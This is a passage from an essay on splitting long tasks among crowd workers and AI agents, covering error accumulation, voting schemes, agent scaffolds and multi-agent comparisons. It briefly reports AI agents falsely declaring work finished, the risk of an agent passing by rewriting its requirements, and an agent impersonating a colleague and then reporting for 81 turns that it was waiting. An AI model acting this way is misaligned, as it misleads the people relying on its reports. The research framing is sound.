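Crowd-work researchers had more success, first with text. In 2011 Aniket Kittur and colleagues presented CrowdForge, a system that split the writing of an encyclopedia article among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One worker wrote an outline, others collected facts for each heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated these articles on New York City higher than articles written by one worker each, and about as good as the one in the Simple English Wikipedia. Such an article is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The paragraph on transport depends very little on the paragraph on history, and readers tolerate awkward transitions between them.

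CrowdForge's designers chose the stages in advance. Another system, Turkomatic, left that choice to the crowd. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a reader's notes on the Turkomatic paper, unsupervised workers had trouble planning. Planning worked on a range of tasks when the workers were more knowledgeable and the person who commissioned the work could review and edit it as it progressed.

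Programming is a harder test, because a change to one function can break another. Thomas LaToza and colleagues tried splitting it into short tasks in *Microtask Programming* (2014), using a system called CrowdCode that tracked how functions and tests depended on each other. When someone changed a function or test, the system generated small jobs for whatever the change affected. Twelve workers wrote 480 lines of code and 61 unit tests in 14.25 person-hours. This is much better than the relay experiment would suggest, although it is one small program. The software, rather than the workers, kept track of how the parts fit together, which also seems significant.

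Other researchers also hired people online but gave them substantial jobs instead of tiny ones. In 2014, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, organized paid experts into sequences of linked tasks planned beforehand, with software managing the handoffs, for example from a designer to a programmer. The teams prototyped designs, developed courses and made animated films in about half the working time that self-managed teams needed.

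Three years later, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine were more pessimistic in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*. They used chat logs, surveys, activity records and the work itself to study 22 workers in six such teams, each building a web application. The planned workflows helped people coordinate, but in many cases also stopped them from changing the plan when the work didn't go as the planner had expected. The researchers argued that all sufficiently complex work needs open-ended adaptation, so complex work may be a fundamental limit for workflows fixed in advance. Six teams on one kind of project can't establish a limit that general, but Brooks described the same difficulty with his late project, where the work had to be divided again halfway through.

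Crowds did better when they could revise the plan. In a system called Mechanical Novel, workers wrote short stories by repeatedly choosing a high-level goal for the next revision and then breaking it into small edits. Their stories were better than those produced by repeated small improvements. Some of the flash-team researchers later built "flash organizations", whose members could rearrange roles and teams during the project, and used them for product design, software and a game. These results count against a rigid chain of short tasks, but they are compatible with a chain in which a person or some part of the system keeps revising how the work is divided.

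### Why the short workers struggled

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, considers these failures entirely predictable. He argues that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide intellectual work, even when everyone means well. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract is for and a lawyer who knows how to write one will usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer. The knowledge needed to divide the job well is split between them, and neither knows what to ask the other.

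Another researcher who agreed with Wentworth described years of designing hardware in teams of about ten. The members had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, or to realize that everyone had misunderstood the customer's requirements. Someone assigned only the laser could not have seen such a solution. This researcher thought the project would fail if a hundred people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

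If these critics are right, the hard part of many problems is working out how to divide them, and a worker who sees only one piece can't do that. In principle, Hugh in HCH can first ask one copy "How should I approach this problem?" and then ask a second copy to carry out the approach. Any number of people in the tree can work on the first question. But each of them still has only a few minutes, and Ought's experience with strategies suggests that this kind of thinking doesn't split easily either.

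Those who are more optimistic reply that the trials were a poor test because the turns were extremely short, most players had little practice, and the groups were tiny compared with the trees that HCH assumes. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted before the first relay that ten-minute turns would go badly. He guessed that one hard problem would take a relay over 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or more than 1,500 turns. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, and he would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on harder problems.

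A simple model suggests why the length of a turn could matter so much. Suppose a player needs c minutes to read the problem, and every minute of useful work adds r minutes of reading for each later player. Once the players have done W minutes of useful work, a new one spends c + rW minutes catching up. Progress stops when this equals the length of the turn, T, so the most a chain can ever achieve is

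W = (T − c) / r.

With c = 3 and r = 0.1, ten-minute turns allow at most 70 minutes of useful work, however many people join, which is too little for the longest problems in the relay. Thirty-minute turns allow 270 minutes. The numbers are invented, but the model fits the player's memory of the ten-page document. If players condense the notes so that r falls by half, the limit doubles. Splitting the problem into self-contained jobs helps even more, because most players then don't need to read the notes at all.

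I find it hard to say from these trials how much of the failure was due to each cause.

The relay players differed simultaneously in skill, practice and luck in whose work they inherited. The optimists' explanation is easier to test, by repeating the relay with trained teams and turns of an hour or more.

### From people to AI workers

Ought used people because the language models of the time couldn't do the work. When it trained GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, to split estimation questions like the one about the frog, the model's steps matched a person's only 15% of the time. Current agents can work for much longer than ten minutes before they need to hand off their work. The experiments are therefore most informative about the strongest reduction claim, that everything splits into pieces of about a minute, and much less informative about pieces that take a day or a week.

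Some of these difficulties should be milder for AI. A model reads a ten-page document in seconds. If it reads ten times as fast as a person but otherwise works at the same speed, c and r in the model above both fall by a factor of ten. The limit for ten-minute turns then rises from 70 minutes to about 16 hours. AI labor is also cheap enough that an eightfold overhead might be acceptable, whereas few employers would pay eight programmers to do the work of one.

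Good procedures are also easier to teach to models than to people. Each relay player had to learn separately how to leave good notes, but a developer who finds a good procedure can give it to every copy of a model at once. Shah made this point about HCH, and Wentworth accepted it, adding that if so much depends on the procedure, testing such procedures on people should be a high priority.

Copies of one model vary less than a crowd, however. In the film-review experiment, the most accurate setting relied on roughly the lowest estimate that any judge gave for a step. A single skeptical reader could therefore reject a step, but this helps only if that reader notices what the others missed. Copies of the same model tend to share habits, so if one overlooks a gap, the others are likely to miss it too. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), a survey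 of 107 papers, found that designers of both crowd workflows and chains of language-model calls seek diverse answers by giving several workers the same job or by letting workers communicate. A designer who starts with a single model may have to add variety deliberately, for instance by varying the instructions or adding a second model.

The same applies to finding a way to divide the problem. One relay participant told Wentworth that progress often didn't accumulate until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. A crowd can include someone like that by chance, but this is much less likely with a thousand copies of a model that can't see how to divide a problem.

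## Keeping errors from accumulating along the chain

The longest chain in Ought's programming relay failed partly because of one wrong line of code that no later player found. An AI that works on a month-long project over hundreds of sessions has far more chances to make such a mistake. Either each step has to go right almost every time, or something has to catch errors before later steps build on them.

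### The arithmetic of a chain

If a task has s steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability p^s. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about 0.004%.

The same arithmetic rewards small improvements. The length at which a chain still succeeds half the time is

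H = ln(0.5) / ln(p),

which is about 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and argue that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

Adding a checker has the same effect as making the worker more accurate. Suppose the checker accepts all good results, catches a share d of the bad ones, and sends those back for a fresh attempt. Each attempt ends in accepted good work with probability p and in accepted bad work with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), so accepted work is right with probability

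q = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

For a worker who is right 99% of the time, this gives:

| Share of errors caught | Accepted steps that are right | Chance that all of 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.999% | 99% |

The retries add only about ten attempts per 1,000 steps. A checker that also rejects good work is more of a problem. If it catches 90% of errors but wrongly rejects a fifth of good results, the chain needs 26% more attempts, and its chance of success falls from 36% to 28%, because every needless retry is another chance to produce a bad result that the checker misses.

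The formula assumes that the checker looks at each step before the next one begins, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. In software projects, test suites do much of this checking, but in many other kinds of work a person has to do it. Very long chains also need a very accurate checker. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps that each have a 99% chance of success, the checker could miss only about one error in 100,000.

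### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how models fail at executing long chains of steps when the plan and the necessary knowledge are supplied. The knowledge was a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. The plan came as one word per turn, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in this test, had to answer without reasoning first, it got fewer than half of its runs right after 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below half. The simple formula was too optimistic because the models' accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on.

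Some of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To isolate another cause, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a series of mistakes the most probable continuation is another mistake.

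With reasoning turned on, so that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because the setup deleted their earlier reasoning, so that they started each turn fresh. For models without reasoning, removing older turns from the context also helped, but telling them to recheck their earlier answers did not stop errors from accumulating.

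Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. An 80% success rate over 2,176 steps corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. But a model can in principle add the numbers in a list in any order, or several at once, so these counts may overstate how well it would do when each step depends on the one before.

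If errors become more frequent as a session goes on, starting new sessions is an advantage in itself. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as rising in a straight line with the number of steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.001 percentage points with every step. A single session of 1,000 steps would then succeed about 0.2% of the time:

| How the 1,000 steps are divided | Chance of no errors |
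|---|---|
| 1 session of 1,000 steps | 0.2% |
| 10 sessions of 100 steps | 22% |
| 100 sessions of 10 steps | 35% |

This argument supports the reduction claim, but it assumes that each new session starts from a correct record of the work so far.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how much depends on that record. Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, had to number each entry in a ledger. Serval changed one of its answers to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When every later message began with the true count, it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. Other additions caused errors. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps when left alone, but it lost count in every run when each message began with a list of the codes it had already seen, even though the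 list helped it spot duplicates.

### Later models and real work

More recent experiments suggest that models can carry exact information through long chains, though not yet dependably. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The model had to make 196 calls to simple tools and carry four large numbers between calls, where one wrong digit would make the fingerprint wrong. The fingerprint was correct in 21 of the 34 completed runs, or about one error per 400 calls. Another 71 runs produced no fingerprint. In some of these the model looped or stopped early, and others were abandoned development runs.

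In this task, the model succeeded only if it could still see its reasoning from earlier turns, whereas Sinha's reasoning models had done well with theirs deleted. This may be because Sinha's models could always see the running total in their last answer, while the MD5 model kept track of its place in the procedure partly in its reasoning. A scaffold that deletes old text to avoid self-conditioning can therefore also delete information the next step needs.

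The strongest models of late 2026 still do worse as steps are added, at least on harder tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step scenes as on short ones, and so did Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold.

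*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for ordinary agent work, from 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These gaps show that errors on real tasks are far from independent. Unlike Sinha's rewritten histories, they don't show that one error causes the next, because some of the difference probably exists because certain tasks are harder throughout.

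The same runs also contradict the assumption that one error ruins the whole task. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, although their reasoning had overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases. A failing test or an error message usually exposed it. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but solved the task only 19% of the time, because their environment gave them less information for fixing them. How far an agent gets along a chain seems to depend at least as much on the checks in its environment as on its own accuracy.

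### A million steps without an error

When a task has no tests, agreement between several attempts can stand in for a checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. Leading reasoning models in 2025 could usually write out a full solution for five or six disks, but their success rate quickly fell to zero with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take at least 1,048,575 moves.

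Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. A new session receives the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one.
2. It answers with a move and the position that results.
3. The system discards the answer if it is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (roughly 550 words).
4. More sessions answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
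5. The winning position goes to the session that handles the next move.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. It had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models the researchers compared. An open-weight model would have been cheaper, but they found OpenAI's service more reliable, which matters over millions of calls. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

To see why such a small lead is enough, suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and there is only one possible wrong answer. Voting stops when one answer leads by k. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k right ones, and that particular sequence of votes has probability

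p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.

Now swap every right vote with a wrong one. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

(1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w.

The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so these are the odds that the vote picks the right answer, and

P(right) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At p = 99%, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is right by 99. A lead of three gives odds of about a million to one, which leaves only a 34% chance of getting a million steps all right. A lead of four gives odds of 96 million to one and raises that chance to 99%. If there are several possible wrong answers, the wrong votes split between them, so the right answer is even more likely to win.

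The table shows the lead k needed for a 95% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Each vote moves the right answer ahead by an average of 2p − 1, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes.

| Accuracy of a single vote | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

GPT-4.1 mini made an error on roughly one answer in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a thousand steps need a lead of three, a million need four and a billion need six. The total cost therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s, where s is the number of steps, which is only a little faster than the length of the task.

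This works only if the pieces are small. If each session made m moves at a time, two sessions would agree only when all m moves matched, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with m. For tasks of this kind, the result supports the strongest form of the reduction claim. A small model solved the puzzle with twenty disks when each session handled only one move, whereas leading models working in a single session had failed beyond about six.

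### Where voting breaks down

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. It comes divided into moves, and the prompt gave a rule for choosing each one: if the last move wasn't of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Finding that rule is most of the intellectual work, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution and not insight. In a preliminary experiment, they also had agents propose ways of splitting a problem and vote on the proposals. This system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy, which is encouraging, but planning a software project is much harder.

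Voting also works only when correct answers can match. Two programmers can solve the same problem correctly with different code, so right answers may get one vote each. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on a set of programming problems and lowered it from 70% to 56.7% on a hard mathematics competition. The competition answers were numbers, which are easy to compare, but on many of the problems a single attempt was right less than half the time.

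When p is below one half, requiring a larger lead makes the right answer less likely to win. If p is 40%, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning with a lead of three and less than a 2% chance with a lead of ten. At that lead, a single such step makes the whole chain fail almost every time, however accurate the model is on the other steps.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two rows of n checkers face each other on a line with one empty cell between them and must swap places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, which succeeded at a million moves, the prompt contained a complete strategy, each session made one move, and the system voted on every move with a lead of three. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 checkers a side, but only 16% of the time with 12, which takes 168 moves.

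The cause was a few positions that o4-mini got wrong more than half the time, while it made almost no errors on the others. It usually knew which move to make but miscopied the resulting board, for example by omitting one red checker from a long row. Pushkin and Abbé responded by making the subtasks larger. When votes disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system voted on those predictions. Even when o4-mini failed from a given position, it often got that position right if it started from an earlier one. The success rate rose to 56% with 12 checkers and was 76% with 13, at more than four times the cost of ordinary voting.

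Splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces was therefore not the best approach, even on a puzzle with a known solution. A session given only one step cannot detect that the step leads to an impossible state.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

The voting formula also assumes that errors are independent. Let c be the chance that every copy of the model makes the same mistake on a given step. However many votes the system collects, a chain of s steps then succeeds at most

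(1 − c)^s

of the time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which a step fails 5.5% of the time and the correlation between attempts is only 0.12. If that correlation comes from shared failures, c is about 0.7%, and a chain of 100 steps would fail about half the time with any number of votes. For a 95% chance of getting through the Hanoi puzzle, c has to be below one in 20 million.

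In two trial runs on 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same position wrong twice, so Meyerson and colleagues had reason to expect few shared errors. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, mainly with overlong and badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers hardly changed the average error rate but removed many of the shared errors.

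One move still took 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Two of these answers gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so the system counted them as separate answers. The vote might have been closer if the positions had also matched.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

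The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together, and a long chain is sensitive to these shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that on two sets of questions, all the models in the pool failed on the same 3% or so of them, several times the share that the average correlation would suggest.

Mixing models may work better for slips than for misconceptions. In Checkers Jumping, different models failed at largely different positions, so a second model could have outvoted or at least disagreed with the first. But when a legal question has a tempting wrong answer, all the models tend to choose it. Shared misconceptions may also make up a larger share of errors as models improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper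 errors, which they are particularly bad at correcting without outside help. If so, voting won't remove the errors that remain in a very reliable model.

### Faults that surface late

All these methods catch an error at the step where it happens. In one run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each report was a reasonable next step for an agent that believed it had asked the right person.

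*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run as an example and analyzes 95 other failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before a fault became visible was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample contains only failures, the figures don't measure how common such faults are. They do suggest that checking each step in isolation would have missed many of them.

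An error found late takes more work to fix because everything built on it has to be redone. Suppose a checker can judge the work only after every k steps, and any error means redoing all k. If each step is correct with probability p, completing a stretch of k steps takes an average of k / p^k steps. At 99% accuracy per step, this adds about 11% to the work if k is 10. If k is 100, the work takes 2.7 times as long, and if k is 500, about 150 times as long.

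Returning to an earlier state is also not always enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

Some decisions can't be judged right or wrong when they are made. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on choices that come up during long tasks, and finds that they do worst when the deciding evidence appears only in much later work. More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.2 percentage points less accurate at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. Having several copies of the model vote on such a choice would probably add little, since they all lack the same evidence.

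A checker that reads the whole run afterwards has that evidence, but finding the fault is still hard. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in agents' runs. The best model found it in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Scout, a much smaller model that they trained for this, did better. When Scout chose among about five complete attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among complete attempts doesn't require anyone to divide the task into verifiable steps, but it requires running the whole task several times, which costs much more for a month-long project than for an hour's work.

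## Passing work between sessions and agents

A new session starts without the old session's mistakes in view, but also without anything the old session understood. Whoever builds a chain of sessions therefore has to decide what each one leaves for the next. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, the company compares the problem to a software project staffed by engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.)

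### One cycle of a scaffold

Anthropic built its scaffold after Claude Opus 4.5 failed to produce a good copy of the claude.ai website from a short request, even with software that summarized the conversation whenever the context window filled up. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what the half-written code was for. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the app already existed and declare the job done.

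The scaffold begins with a setup session that writes a script to start the app, a file for progress notes, and a list of over 200 features, all marked as failing. The session then saves everything in Git, a program that keeps every saved version of the code with a short message. One entry on the list says that the "New Chat" button opens a fresh conversation, and it includes test steps such as clicking the button and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar.

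Every later session goes through the same cycle, which *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's engineering posts, outlines:

1. The agent reads the progress notes and the Git history to find out what earlier sessions did.
2. It starts the app and checks that the basic functions still work.
3. It picks one failing feature from the list.
4. It writes the code for that feature.
5. It tests the feature in a browser, clicking through the app as a user would.
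6. It marks the feature as passing, saves the code in Git, and adds to the progress notes.
7. The session ends, and the scaffold starts a new one with an empty context window.

The agent may change only the pass mark on the list, not the descriptions, because otherwise it could finish the project by rewriting the requirements.

Before any other work begins, the setup session lists more than 200 features, each a small, self-contained job like the ones that helped in Ought's programming relay. Working on one feature at a time makes a session less likely to run out of context halfway through, and a late session can tell from the features still failing that the project isn't finished. Writing the list is easiest when the target already exists, as with a copy of a website. If the list divides the project badly, the working sessions aren't allowed to change it. Retelny and colleagues found the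 same weakness in human teams with fixed workflows.

### What summaries, notes and helpers lose

When a context window fills up, the scaffold can have the model summarize the conversation, replace the old text with the summary and carry on. Anthropic calls this compaction. It lets the same agent continue, but somebody has to choose what goes into the summary, and Anthropic notes that a model must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The losses also compound. If each summary keeps a share r of the details that will turn out to matter, and no later step recovers the rest, the share left after k summaries is

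r^k.

At 90% per summary, 59% of these details are left after five summaries and 35% after ten.

Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, also started wrapping up their work too early as they approached what they estimated to be their context limit, a habit that Anthropic's engineers call context anxiety. Summarizing the session did not fix this. According to *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), only a reset worked, in which a new session starts with a written handoff from the old one.

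The hundredth session can read exactly what the third one wrote in a file, whereas a repeatedly summarized conversation loses detail. But the file contains only what somebody thought to write down. A session that finishes a feature may not mention the two designs it tried and rejected, so a later session may try them again. Notes also go out of date when the code changes, and every session uses part of its context window to read them. The Git history is more reliable, but it records what changed much more often than why.

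Some information is also easy to leave out of any file, such as the MD5 model's current step in the procedure, which it tracked in its reasoning.

A scaffold can also keep a context window from filling up by sending parts of the work to helper agents. Each helper works in its own session and returns only its result. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice, a helper may use tens of thousands of tokens and return 1,000 to 2,000. If it uses 40,000 and returns 1,500, the main agent sees less than 4% of the text. The main agent therefore doesn't have to read forty web pages to learn one fact, but it can't easily tell whether the helper searched thoroughly or gave up early.

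A helper can also find something that another helper needs to know. In an example from Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, one helper reviews a program's security and another reviews its overall design. If the first finds a flaw in the login system that affects the design, the main agent has to notice the connection and tell the second. Critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

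### A manager with workers, or equals in one workspace

Developers usually organize several agents in one of two ways. In one, a managing agent hands out the work. This agent has an overview, but everything it learns about the project has to fit in its context window. In the other, agents work as equals in a shared workspace. In the version Anthropic describes, a coordinator starts several agents, which take tasks from a common queue, work on them independently for many steps and report when they finish.

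A peer agent that works for a long time on an online shop's inventory code builds up knowledge of it, while a helper agent that ends after returning one result does not. But with peers, there may be no agent that reads all the work, and two peers may edit the same file or build parts that rest on different assumptions.

In the June 2025 post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan argued against dividing work among agents. Yan is a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares dividing a task to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost at each retelling.

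In Yan's example, agents build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another makes a bird that doesn't match the background or move like the one in the original game, and a final agent has to combine the two. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, gives two principles that would prevent this. Agents should share the full record of what they have done instead of single messages, and developers should remember that every action involves unstated decisions, which may conflict.

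In the online shop, an agent that stores prices as whole numbers of cents has made such a decision, even if it never mentions the choice. Another agent that reads those numbers as dollars will then list a $20 shirt at $2,000. A manager could have specified the unit in advance, but it would have to foresee hundreds of similar choices.

This argument is weaker against sessions that run one after another. A later session can look at the stored prices before writing the page that displays them. It will still miss decisions that leave no trace in the code, such as a feature an earlier session deliberately left out.

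The same month, Anthropic published a much more favorable account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*. It describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts helpers that search the web in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. The lead agent saves its plan to a file at the start because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent split this into smaller tasks for its helpers and got the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

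The team also used far more computation. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. We therefore can't tell how much of the 90.2% gain came from dividing the work and how much came from using more tokens. Separating the two is hard because a single agent may have no good way to use four times as many tokens once its context window is full.

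The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic thought that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Anthropic's helper agents mostly read, and they can read the same web page without affecting each other, while agents that edit the same program can undo each other's work.

Ten months after its original post, Cognition moved partway toward Anthropic's position. It reported that a narrower class of multi-agent systems works, in which several agents contribute intelligence but changes are made one at a time. According to ZenML's summary of this April 2026 follow-up, Cognition's review agent catches an average of two bugs per proposed set of code changes, 58% of them severe. Cognition also uses managing agents on week-long tasks that involve several sets of changes, although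 it still finds it hard to train models to delegate and communicate well. These are Cognition's figures about its own product, and they don't include a comparison with a single agent doing the same week-long tasks.

### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a better controlled comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With six benchmarks and five arrangements, this came to 260 configurations, because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. The arrangements were:

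- one agent working alone;
- isolated workers, whose outputs the system simply joined together;
- a manager with workers;
- equals who exchanged messages in several rounds;
- a hybrid, in which workers had a manager but could also message each other.

The single agent and the teams had the same tools, prompts and total budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that the single agent had to itself. The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate under two of the team arrangements.

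| Task | One agent | Manager with workers | Isolated workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web search | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Teams of equals did somewhat better than managed teams on web search (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%), but their performance fell 41.5% on crafting. Across all tasks and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3%.

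The transcripts from the two extreme cases show why results varied so much. When assessing a company merger, one worker can look at news and regulation, another at official filings and a third at the effect on operations, without waiting for the others. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks in a grid and crafts the wall. A managed team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third worker did anything useful, and the messages used up budget that the single agent could use for thinking.

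In Kim's web-search test, the best arrangement raised success by 9.2% with equal budgets, about a tenth of the 90.2% gain that Anthropic reported for its research system with unequal budgets. The tests and models differed, but the gap makes it plausible that most of Anthropic's gain came from the extra computation.

The costs of coordination grew quickly with team size. For n agents, Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns as

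turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

which predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a managed team took 27.7. The average budget was 4,800 tokens per attempt, so the single agent had about 670 tokens for each turn and the managed team about 170. Ten agents would have about 30, which is barely a sentence or two.

This budget also limits what we can conclude about long tasks from the experiment. It amounts to roughly 3,500 words of reasoning, which is unlikely to fill a single agent's context. On a month-long project, the main reason for using many sessions is that the work doesn't fit into one. Kim and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that dividing a task is wasteful when one agent could hold all of it in context, but little evidence about tasks too large for any single agent.

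Managers did seem to help catch omissions. Single agents overlooked something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 8.3% for managed teams. This somewhat weakens the comparison with a game of telephone, at least when one agent collects all the reports. Kim and colleagues also report that isolated workers amplified errors 17.2 times and managed teams only 4.4 times, but these factors need more caution because they are estimates based on token use in the transcripts. Measured by failed tasks, the reported increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

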